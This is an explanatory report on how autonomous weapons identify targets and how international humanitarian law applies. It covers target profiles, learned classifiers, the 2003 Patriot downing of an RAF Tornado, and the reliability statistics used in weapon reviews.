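# Predictability, Reliability and Transparency of Target Identification in Autonomous Weapons

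## How an autonomous weapon identifies a target, and the law that applies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. A person switches it on and decides where and for how long it will run. Its sensors then measure the surroundings, its software compares the measurements with a stored description of a target (the target profile), and a match triggers a strike. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way since about 1980, and landmines have done so, crudely, for much longer. Armed forces now want to use the same method against more kinds of target in more places. As a result, what anyone can know beforehand about the things a weapon will strike has changed from an engineering question into a legal and diplomatic one.

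### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the January 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense defines them as weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this definition rests mainly on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note that it is broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines.

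Britain's Ministry of Defence used to define "autonomous" more narrowly, reserving it for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it owned no such weapons. The broad definition is better for examining what a weapon will strike, because that question arises for a landmine as much as for a drone with a neural network. States have also moved towards the broad definition. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in Geneva that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed on a characterisation close to the American one. The text, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), adds that the engagement "results in loss of life".

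Several similar systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone may fly itself for hours, but a pilot watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. A homing missile steers itself, but toward a vehicle the gunner chose. American policy calls such missiles semi-autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target. It excludes decision-support software too, which may search surveillance data and suggest targets but applies no force itself; a person has to act on its output.

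A weapon is still autonomous when a human supervises it. The operator may watch a screen and be able to press a stop button, but the weapon will fire if the operator does nothing. Academic writers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" the supervised autonomous one.

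The boundary of a weapon is less clear when its parts are networked. A sensor may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may label it, and a third machine may fire, and the combination of machines can change with the circumstances. EJIL: Talk! points out that, under the GGE's wording, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination makes up "the weapon".

### One engagement, step by step

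The US Navy developed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to protect ships, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), its cycle is search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, all without operator input. A simplified engagement by a gun of this type runs as follows.

Once a crew member activates the automatic mode, the engagement needs no further human act. The radar sweeps the sky and receives echoes (sensing). Most of them come from waves, rain and birds, so the software has to pick out one that behaves like a solid moving object (detection). It then works out the object's speed and course and compares them with the target profile (classification). An object matches if it is fast, approaching, and on course to hit the ship. If several objects match at once, the software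 ranks them and takes the most urgent first (selection). Then the gun fires, and the radar checks whether the object is still flying.

An autonomous weapon can fail at any of these steps, for different reasons. The ICRC distinguishes between the design of the target profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the performance of the software and hardware that trigger the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself. A gun may hit exactly what its software selected and still hit the wrong object, because the profile was too broad or the radar measured the object's course incorrectly. Figures for the accuracy of the strike do not measure these errors.

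The word "selection" also obscures the fact that someone decided beforehand to count fast, approaching objects as targets. Sari writes that the operator usually picks a category and the system searches for members of it. In his account, neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. Military staffs narrow down possible targets over many stages before an attack. A deployed weapon has far less computing power and information than a headquarters, and it does only the last part of this work. A mistaken strike may therefore result as easily from someone's choice of category months earlier as from the weapon's software.

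### Written rules and learned recognition

The gun's profile consists of a few written conditions. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), distinguishes systems that follow predefined steps using set parameters from those that use AI to derive their behaviour from data.

When the conditions for identifying a target are written down, an engineer can read the rule and work out what else would satisfy it. If the rule requires high speed and a closing course, the engineer can tell without testing that a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship would also satisfy it. The crew can plan around the danger by keeping friendly aircraft away or switching off the automatic mode. The Dutch peace organisation PAX similarly says of older defensive systems, in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), that the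 operator is more likely to understand what might trigger the use of force where the target profile is fixed and simple.

Suppose a drone carries a camera and an image classifier trained to recognise tanks. Engineers don't write a description of a tank for the classifier. They collect many pictures, people label each one "tank" or "not tank", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its output matches the labels on most of the pictures. In use, the model gives each camera image a score for "tank", and the weapon treats as a target anything that scores above a threshold somebody has set. In an invented example, the score might be 0.91 and the threshold 0.85. The target profile is then the combined effect of the pictures, labels, trained numbers and threshold, rather than a description that a person can read. For the most part, the way to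 find out whether a tractor under a tarpaulin or a tank that burned out last week would score above 0.85 is to test the model on such images.

Written rules have limits too. A long list of them becomes hard to survey, and sensor noise affects both written rules and learned recognition. A rule such as "fast and closing" works well over open sea but can't tell a tank from a lorry on a village street. Developers turn to learned recognition for cases like that because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for them, but people cannot simply read the target profiles it produces.

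If a model keeps learning during a mission instead of staying fixed after training, the model in the field may no longer be the one the testers examined. Lundgren and Wood think that such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing that lawful fielding requires, and the ICRC concludes that they would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

### Why the user does not know what the weapon will strike

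A soldier who fires a guided missile at a lorry has a particular lorry in mind, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has in mind a type of target, an area and a period of time. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) attribute this difference to the fact that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the use of force. The user can therefore decide to use force further in advance, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. As a result, those who configure and employ the weapon will not necessarily know the exact targets, place or time.

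A loitering munition carries its own warhead and circles over an area until it detects a target. An officer might send one out for two hours to look for enemy radars. At launch, the officer knows what type of emission will trigger it and roughly where it will fly, but not whether it will find a radar, which one it will find, or whether an ambulance will have parked alongside by then. Better recognition software would not remove this uncertainty. Even a system that never mistook anything else for a radar would not account for the ambulance unless its designers had given it a way to detect and allow for one.

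The extent of this ignorance varies, though. A ship's gun in automatic mode on the open sea, with a crew watching, covers a small volume of sky in which very little moves at the speed of a missile. The ICRC observes that the chance of the situation changing between activation and strike grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how fast things move on the ground. Users can therefore predict somewhat better what a weapon will strike if they restrict where, when and against what they activate it.

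### How armed forces use these weapons now

According to the ICRC, users of current autonomous weapons typically target missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers and similar measures. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, because armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions and harmed civilians as a result.

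The ICRC gives no counts for this account, and it cites a 2015 working paper for its remarks on supervised defensive systems. It also advocates a treaty and presents the restrictions it recommends as grounded in existing practice. But Sari, who disagrees with the ICRC on an important point of law, gives a similar account, in which the targets so far have mainly been objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places mostly free of civilians.

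The restrictions on how autonomous weapons are used are being relaxed. The ICRC lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, more autonomy in weapons generally, and use against more kinds of targets and in more situations, including in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments, because it can process several streams of data at once and recognise targets in more changeable surroundings. If they are right, good experience with guns at sea will be a poor guide to future use, since the restrictions that made those guns manageable are the ones being relaxed. Peacetime experience is not a safe guide to war either, because an enemy will try to hack, spoof and deceive the weapon.

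### The rules of war that bear on identification

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has few rules written specifically for autonomous weapons, and these are mainly about mines. Its general rules still apply to autonomous weapons.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes to military action by its nature, but a civilian bus does so only while it carries troops. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the bus to show why such targets are riskier for an autonomous weapon, since the bus may be carrying civilians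 again by the time of the strike. Distinction also protects soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering, even if the weapon's sensors detect their uniforms.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To apply it, a commander needs some idea of who will be near the target, which is difficult when the target's location is not yet determined. The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

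IHL bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that they cannot be directed at a specific military objective or that their effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Whether a weapon falls under this ban depends on its normal or expected uses. A weapon that is not banned can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of a user who activates a system against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

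Lawyers disagree about when the user must have met these duties. The ICRC holds that commanders must satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object, which nobody has yet identified at activation, so the user cannot fully discharge it then. Compliance on the ICRC's reading depends mainly on what the user can foresee, whereas Sari's reading leaves part of the verification until after launch, possibly to the machine, and so depends more on how well the machine recognises people and objects. Either way, the user must know what the weapon is liable to match.

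Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also imposes a duty long before any attack. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer. It does not bind the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The ICRC considers such reviews important for every state, and holds that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including a change brought about by machine learning. Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review or how closely the reviewer must examine the weapon's inner workings.

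### Reliability, predictability and transparency

People who argue about autonomous weapons tend to conflate reliability, predictability and transparency. Reliability is how often a system performs its function correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a particular person can foresee what the system will do, including its errors, in given circumstances. Transparency is how far those who must judge the system can inspect its workings, data and records.

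An anti-personnel mine with a pressure plate can be reliable and transparent without being predictable in whom it harms. If it explodes 99 times in 100 when somebody treads on it, it reliably does what its makers built it to do. Its mechanism is transparent because a drawing can show how the plate, spring and detonator act on one another. The soldier who buries it can be confident that it will explode when someone steps on it, but cannot predict whether that person will be an enemy scout the next morning or a farmer years after the war.

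The soldier does not know who will walk over that ground, and neither more tests of the fuse nor a closer look at the drawing would supply that information. The remedies that states first tried are consistent with this. Rules agreed in 1996 call for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live, which change the surroundings or the period of use but not the trigger. An overwhelming majority of states judged this insufficient for mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they chose to ban those mines altogether. If a learned classifier replaces the pressure plate, the user still does not know who will come, and also cannot be sure which of those people the classifier will match.

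## How legal targets become machine categories

The law defines a target largely by what it contributes to the enemy's military action, whereas sensors measure weight, heat, shape, sound, speed or radio emissions. Neither a pressure plate nor an image classifier measures whether somebody is a lawful target. People therefore have to choose measurable features to stand in for legal status, and the weapon strikes whatever has those features. Target categorisation is the series of choices that leads from the legal definition to those features. A mistake in any of these choices can send a weapon against the wrong object even though every part works as its makers intended.

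### What a target profile takes in

*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36, describes this substitution and contrasts it with the use of ordinary guns. Someone who shells a crossroads chooses a place and a time and needs no formal description of the target, which can be anything that is there when the shell lands. A weapon with a target profile instead applies force to a "what". The paper concludes that such a weapon attacks the source of a certain pattern of sensor data, rather than things as a person would understand them.

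The things that match a target profile are rarely the same as those its designers intended. In the paper's example, an anti-personnel mine goes off under anything heavier than 10 kg, which includes enemy soldiers but also farmers, most children and many animals. Far fewer things would set off an anti-vehicle mine that requires 150 kg, but a school bus would do so as readily as a troop carrier. A profile built from the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships might match almost nothing else.

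A narrower profile will miss real targets whose sensor data do not quite fit it, so designers have a reason to loosen it. Users of a loose profile must then make sure that nothing else that matches it is nearby. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose the area contains four armoured vehicles and thirty-six civilian cars, and the weapon makes one strike, on the first engine it finds. If it is equally likely to find any of them first, it has a one in ten chance of hitting a military vehicle and a nine in ten chance of hitting a civilian car, even when it works as designed. Article 36 also warns that testers who try such a weapon only on armoured vehicles must not tell the commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

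### The choices behind a category

Developers first decide which classes the software will use. Several armies use the same tracked hull for both a troop carrier and an armoured ambulance. If the list of classes has only one entry for that hull, the software will label the ambulance correctly according to that list, and the weapon will attack a vehicle that the law specially protects. More accurate recognition could not fix this error.

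They also choose the features that stand in for legal status, or leave a training procedure to find them. A feature that is easy to recognise may still be a poor substitute. Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so its shape does not show which side it belongs to. Article 36 points out that when features are learned, the things that wrongly trigger a match may look nothing like the target to a person. Where the targets are people, the substitutes may be age, sex or ethnicity, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Article 36 mentions suggestions that US assessments of drone strikes presumed dead men of military age to be combatants. Yet under the US military's own manual, as Sari notes, being a man of military age is not sufficient grounds for attack.

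Annotators need a rule for labelling the training data. If the rule is to name the kind of object, they will label a photograph of a burned-out tank "tank", and the model will learn to classify wrecks as tanks. If the rule is to mark lawful targets, they will need facts that the photograph may not contain, such as whether the crew had surrendered or which army owned the vehicle. They will guess from the surroundings, and training will fit the model to their guesses. Testing the model against labels made by the same rule cannot expose the problem, because agreement with the annotators counts as success.

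Someone must also set the threshold, and the law gives little guidance. Sari compares how certain different states require an attacker to be. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial"; Norway requires that a person or object be more likely than not a lawful target; France and Spain require reasonable certainty; and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief. Only Norway's standard comes close to a number. Sari thinks it is misguided to look for a fixed level, since the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. A single stored threshold cannot vary with these factors. A score of 0.91 for "tank" also does not mean a 91 per cent chance that the object is a lawful target, because the score concerns the label and not the legal status.

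Finally, some objects belong to none of a classifier's classes. A common type of classifier divides a total of 1 among its classes. It computes a raw score for each class, raises *e* to that score, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all classes. Suppose a model has only the classes "tank" and "lorry", and a combine harvester receives raw scores of 3.0 and 0.8. The share for "tank" is e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^0.8), or about 0.90, which passes a threshold of 0.85. The share is this high because the harvester resembles a tank more than a lorry and the two shares must add up to 1. If the model had a third class, "other", and the harvester scored 3.5 on it, the share for "tank" would be about 0.36.

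An attacker in doubt about an object must generally presume that it is civilian. Some participants in the international debate have therefore proposed profiles of things to spare, for instance a weapon that holds its fire when it detects an ambulance. The organisation Article 36 is wary of such profiles because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, their markings may be hidden or dirty, and a list of protected things shifts the burden onto civilians to look like something on the list. It also warns that commanders might start using the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. This last worry seems the most serious, because a profile that only withholds fire does not by itself harm civilians. To address it, Article 36 proposes that operators could have the safeguard but would have to estimate civilian harm as if it did not work.

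### Nature, location, purpose and use

How well a measurable feature can indicate an object's legal status depends on why the object is a military objective. Some objects are military objectives by their nature, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. Others are civilian until their location, use or purpose changes their status. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill (location), a hotel that temporarily houses troops (use) and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross (purpose, meaning intended future use). Even a tank does not qualify automatically, because the rule also requires a definite military advantage.

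Objects that are military by nature suit a target profile better because their contribution to the enemy's war effort varies less from hour to hour and they usually look less like civilian objects. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine, whereas a profile of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will easily match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. How much this would help depends on how well sensor data can establish an object's status and how long that status lasts.

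Cameras, radar and heat sensors may show that an object is a tank, what model it is and whether its engine is warm. They are less able to show whether it is still an enemy tank. Its crew may have abandoned it, the attacker's own side may have captured it, or it may be a wreck whose destruction would bring no military advantage. Most of these changes take longer than the flight of a short-range missile, but they could happen while a weapon loiters for two hours. A crew can also climb out and surrender in less than a minute.

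A bus that carried troops yesterday may not be a military objective today, and a camera image showing that it is a bus does little to settle the question. The soldiers have gone, and destroying the bus now would probably achieve nothing. An intelligence record of yesterday's journey could even make misidentification more likely if software raises the score because of past military use. The bus would be a military objective by purpose if the enemy meant to use it again tonight. Someone would have to find out what the enemy intends, however, and the ICRC says the cues for this are too varied and dependent on context to put into a general profile. If sensors saw armed soldiers boarding, that would be real evidence of present military use, but only until the soldiers got off.

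The legal status of a person who may be surrendering depends on what they are trying to express, and it can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder a weapon. A wounded soldier may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave incoherently in pain. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret such situations, though it bases this on legal reasoning and examples rather than trials of any recognition system. Software may well get better at recognising postures, but even if it detected every signal correctly, someone would still have to decide what some of them mean. Belgium and France, among others, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate.

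### Which parts of verification a classifier can perform

Sari illustrates his view that verification concerns the individual target with the example of mobile rocket launchers. As a class they are military objectives by nature, but that does not tell anyone whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. He divides the duty into four parts:

- *Information gathering*: collecting evidence about the object and, where the law makes it relevant, about the wider situation.
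- *Reliability assessment*: judging how far to trust that evidence, including whether the enemy may have planted it.
- *Legal characterisation*: deciding whether something with these properties is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully strike.
- *Individuation*: confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the evidence and the legal judgement relate.

In the weapons that Sari examines, humans complete the legal characterisation before launch. They decide which categories count as military objectives, write or approve the profiles, and set the required level of certainty. The weapon carries out the other three parts, wholly or partly. The classifier does only some of this work. Sensors gather the information, and tracking software follows the object as the weapon approaches. The classifier assigns the object to a category and produces a score, which is one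 input to a reliability assessment. The score does not indicate whether the object is a decoy unless the developers prepared for decoys.

Weapons differ in how much they depend on the classifier. Sari models his simpler case on the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures. When it finds a match, it dives on the radar, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. In his view, the emission is the feature that defines the category, so the match applies the operator's legal judgement directly. That holds as long as nobody else in the area operates the same type of radar.

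Sari's harder case is another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with learned image recognition. In standard use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area by itself for two categories, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, then ranks what it finds and tracks its chosen target until impact. This weapon would rely on learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its matches would be only as good as those proxies. If it also adjusted its features or thresholds in use, it would begin to change the legal category that humans had approved.

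The word "identify" obscures these differences. Sari counts at least five senses of it in the Geneva debates, from detecting that something is there to legally classifying it as a military objective. The dominant sense is matching sensor data against a stored profile. Some delegations welcomed the word in the draft text because they thought it strengthened the link with the principle of distinction, but only the legal sense does so.

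Sari's four parts also clarify his disagreement with the ICRC, which accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but reserves every determination of lawfulness to humans. He argues that the two cannot be fully separated, because a machine that matches an object to a profile at a required level of confidence is already doing some of the verification that the law requires. He adds that since no operator can classify an object that nobody has found yet, the ICRC must either hold that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which it does not, or give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

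This objection is strong where lawful and unlawful targets are mixed together, but weaker where they are not. If a commander knows that anything matching the target profile in a stretch of open sea will be an enemy missile, the judgement made at activation covers whichever missile comes, and little of the legal judgement depends on the machine. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, places and durations would push use towards such conditions.

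### Writing the legal tests into software

Proportionality also depends on a target that nobody has located yet, and Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its data back to a human, which slows the attack. Its programmers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects possible civilian harm, which makes it less useful. Or they can automate the proportionality assessment, but he thinks current AI systems lack the necessary judgement.

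Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch how the automated version might work. They express three rules of the law as comparisons between possible attacks, where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA the expected military advantage:

- *Proportionality*: an attack is legal if IH/MA does not exceed a limit, p.
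- *Minimising harm*: among the available attacks, choose the one with the lowest IH/MA.
- *Choice between targets*: where two targets offer about the same advantage, attack the one with the lower IH.

Learned models would predict the outcomes of each possible attack and estimate its harm and advantage. Explicit rules would then apply the legal tests, so that a person could check how the system reached its result. For example, if the harm is 3, the advantage is 10 and the limit on their ratio is 0.5, a person can see that the attack passes because 0.3 is below the limit.

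However, the legal difficulty now lies in choosing the numbers. In the proposal, human annotators would score a large set of outcomes for military advantage, civilian life and other values, and a model would learn to imitate their scores. Two groups of annotators could score the same civilian deaths and the same destroyed bridge differently, and the formula would then give different results even if it worked as designed. The law doesn't specify a value for p either. The second rule can also favor the more harmful of two attacks. Suppose one attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and another has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4. Their ratios of harm to advantage are 0.2 and 0.25, so the rule selects the first. Kwik and colleagues can defend this result because the law lets a commander take lost military advantage into account, but many commanders might reasonably choose otherwise.

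None of the three formulas tests whether the target is a military objective, so the design must get that answer from another source. Kwik and colleagues, who offer the design as a concept and built no system, concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult. They mention telling military from civilian aircraft as a task likely to become feasible sooner. In Kuwait in 2003, however, a crew and its equipment failed at the seemingly easier task of telling an aircraft from a missile, with fatal results.

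### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit ZG710, the second of two Royal Air Force Tornados returning from a mission over Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, explains why the battery fired.

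The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, was coming straight towards them. The system queried the object electronically to check whether it was friendly and received no reply. The object now met all the classification criteria, and the crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

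The Patriot computer classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The mistake was to use criteria written for missiles worldwide in a single country, on a route friendly aircraft were taking home, and the computer made no error of calculation in applying them.

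The identification equipment should have prevented the mistake. An aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder answers queries from the ground in several modes. All coalition aircraft used the unencrypted Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the crew might have had no cockpit warning of it. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled that mode too.

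A missing transponder reply thus served as a proxy for hostility. The proxy failed because friendly aircraft with broken transponders, like enemy missiles, do not reply. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

People still had to decide whether to fire after the system classified the target, so the engagement was not autonomous in the strict sense. They had about one minute. The Ministry of Defence reported that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and did not prepare them to recognise specific Iraqi ones or spot false alarms. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles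 for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking friendly and enemy aircraft.

Such training makes automation bias more likely, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, but this crew had hardly any other evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. It thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably also have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The Board also criticised the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, the rules of engagement, and return routes that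 took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and cited the wide classification criteria as well as the transponder. The British account is more convincing because the transponder fault explains why a safeguard failed, but not why the computer classified a landing aircraft as a missile.

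McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, an engineering thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzes the accident through the interactions between components, using a theory that accidents can happen in complex systems even if no part has failed. The Tornado case only partly fits this theory, because one part, in the aircraft, probably did fail. The battery's classification software and Mode 4 equipment worked as designed, and its crew acted as trained.

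The Ministry of Defence's published remedies deal mainly with the British side: a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off, and closer coordination of airspace. None narrows the Patriot's criteria, which the United States controlled. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot systems had been working with too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted two incidents in which Patriot units fired on their own side during the main combat phase of the war. These incidents made up 18 per cent of all Patriot engagements, which implies a total of about eleven.

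## What a run of tests can show about reliability

In the main combat phase of the Iraq war, Patriot units fired on their own side twice in about eleven engagements. This error rate comes from actual combat, but eleven engagements are too few to distinguish a weapon that rarely fires on its own side from one that does so half the time. If every engagement carried the same independent risk of such an error, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that risk would run from about 2 to about 52 per cent. The count also leaves out every friendly aircraft that flew past a battery unharmed, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk to a single flight.

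Tests before a war should produce better figures, because testers can repeat them and choose what the weapon encounters. What the tests show about reliability depends a good deal on how the system's function is defined. Backstrom and Henderson (2012), in *New capabilities in warfare*, an article on the engineering side of weapon reviews, quote an American definition of munition reliability as the probability of "successful detonation". Under that definition, a loitering munition that hits a school bus counts as a success if it detonates. They argue that for weapons with automatic target recognition, reliability must also cover whether the weapon selects the right target.

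### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A recognition system can label a real target as a target or miss it, and it can pass over a harmless object or label it as a target, which is a false positive. Engineers tabulate the counts of these four outcomes in a confusion matrix. In the invented example below, a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets.

| | Labelled "target" | Not labelled "target" |
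|---|---|---|
| Real targets (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Other objects (9,900) | 99 | 9,801 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 95 out of 100, or 95 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly labels as targets, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of its "target" labels that are correct, here 95 out of 194, or about 49 per cent.

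Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not distinguish missed targets from wrongly matched objects. The system in the table has an accuracy of 98.96 per cent, but a system that never labelled anything as a target would score 99 per cent on the same objects and be useless. A system that found only one of the 100 targets and wrongly matched five other objects would make 104 errors, the same number as the system in the table, and so have the same accuracy. It would endanger far fewer civilians but leave almost every enemy vehicle untouched.

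Even the false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of object, because it is an average over everything that is not a target. Suppose the 9,900 non-targets include 50 armoured ambulances, and 40 of the 99 false positives are ambulances. The overall rate is still 1 per cent, but the system would attack four in five ambulances. Testers can expose this only by giving each important kind of non-target its own row in the table, with enough examples in each to support a conclusion.

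### When targets are rare

Precision depends on how common targets are, which is known as the base rate. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the share of objects that are targets, then

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false positives, a base rate of one in 100 gives the precision of 49 per cent already calculated. If only one object in 1,000 is a target, then 100,000 objects include 100 targets, of which the system finds 95, and 99,900 other objects, of which it wrongly matches 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9 per cent. On a test range where half the objects were targets, the same system would have a precision of about 99 per cent. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why a precision figure from a test range should not be assumed to hold on a battlefield.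 Detection and false-positive rates are more likely to hold, provided that the objects and conditions are similar.

Article 36's example of the heat-seeking weapon among four armoured vehicles and thirty-six cars is the extreme case of the same formula. The weapon matches every running engine, so *d* and *f* are both 100 per cent, and its precision equals the base rate of one in ten.

Backstrom and Henderson use a cruder calculation. They take a required functioning rate of 95 per cent, which might be set for whether a weapon explodes, and apply it to target recognition. They write that this would correspond to a weapon that fires at an unlawful target one time in twenty, and ask whether anyone would accept that. The comparison is vivid, but it holds only if 95 per cent is the weapon's precision, meaning the share of the objects it identifies as targets that really are targets. If the 5 per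 cent of failures are all missed targets, they harm no civilians directly. If 5 per cent is the false-positive rate, the weapon detects 95 per cent of targets, and one object in 100 is a target, about 84 per cent of the objects it identifies as targets are not targets.

The number of objects a weapon examines matters as well as the mix. A weapon with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent that examines 1,000 harmless objects on a flight has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. Backstrom and Henderson quote a Pentagon advisory panel that warned, in its report on the Patriot, that even very improbable failures can lead to attacks on friendly forces when observations run into the millions.

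The user has some control over both numbers. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to ask only whether the systems themselves are reliable enough. The base rate gives one reason to agree, because a commander can greatly raise the weapon's precision without changing its software by sending it over a column of enemy armour instead of a busy road. But the commander needs the detection and false-positive rates to work out how much difference this makes, so those rates still have to be measured.

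### Thresholds and confidence scores

Both error rates depend on the threshold at which the system declares a match. Backstrom and Henderson imagine that, in past experience, a 90 per cent match with stored data has reliably confirmed an enemy target, and that a new object matches by 81 per cent. Most people would know what to do with a match of 100 or 30 per cent, but 81 per cent is harder to judge. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more real targets. In a hypothetical case, raising the threshold might cut the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate from 95 to 70 per cent. With one target per 1,000 objects, precision would rise from about 9 to about 41 per cent, but the weapon would miss 30 per cent of real targets instead of 5 per cent.

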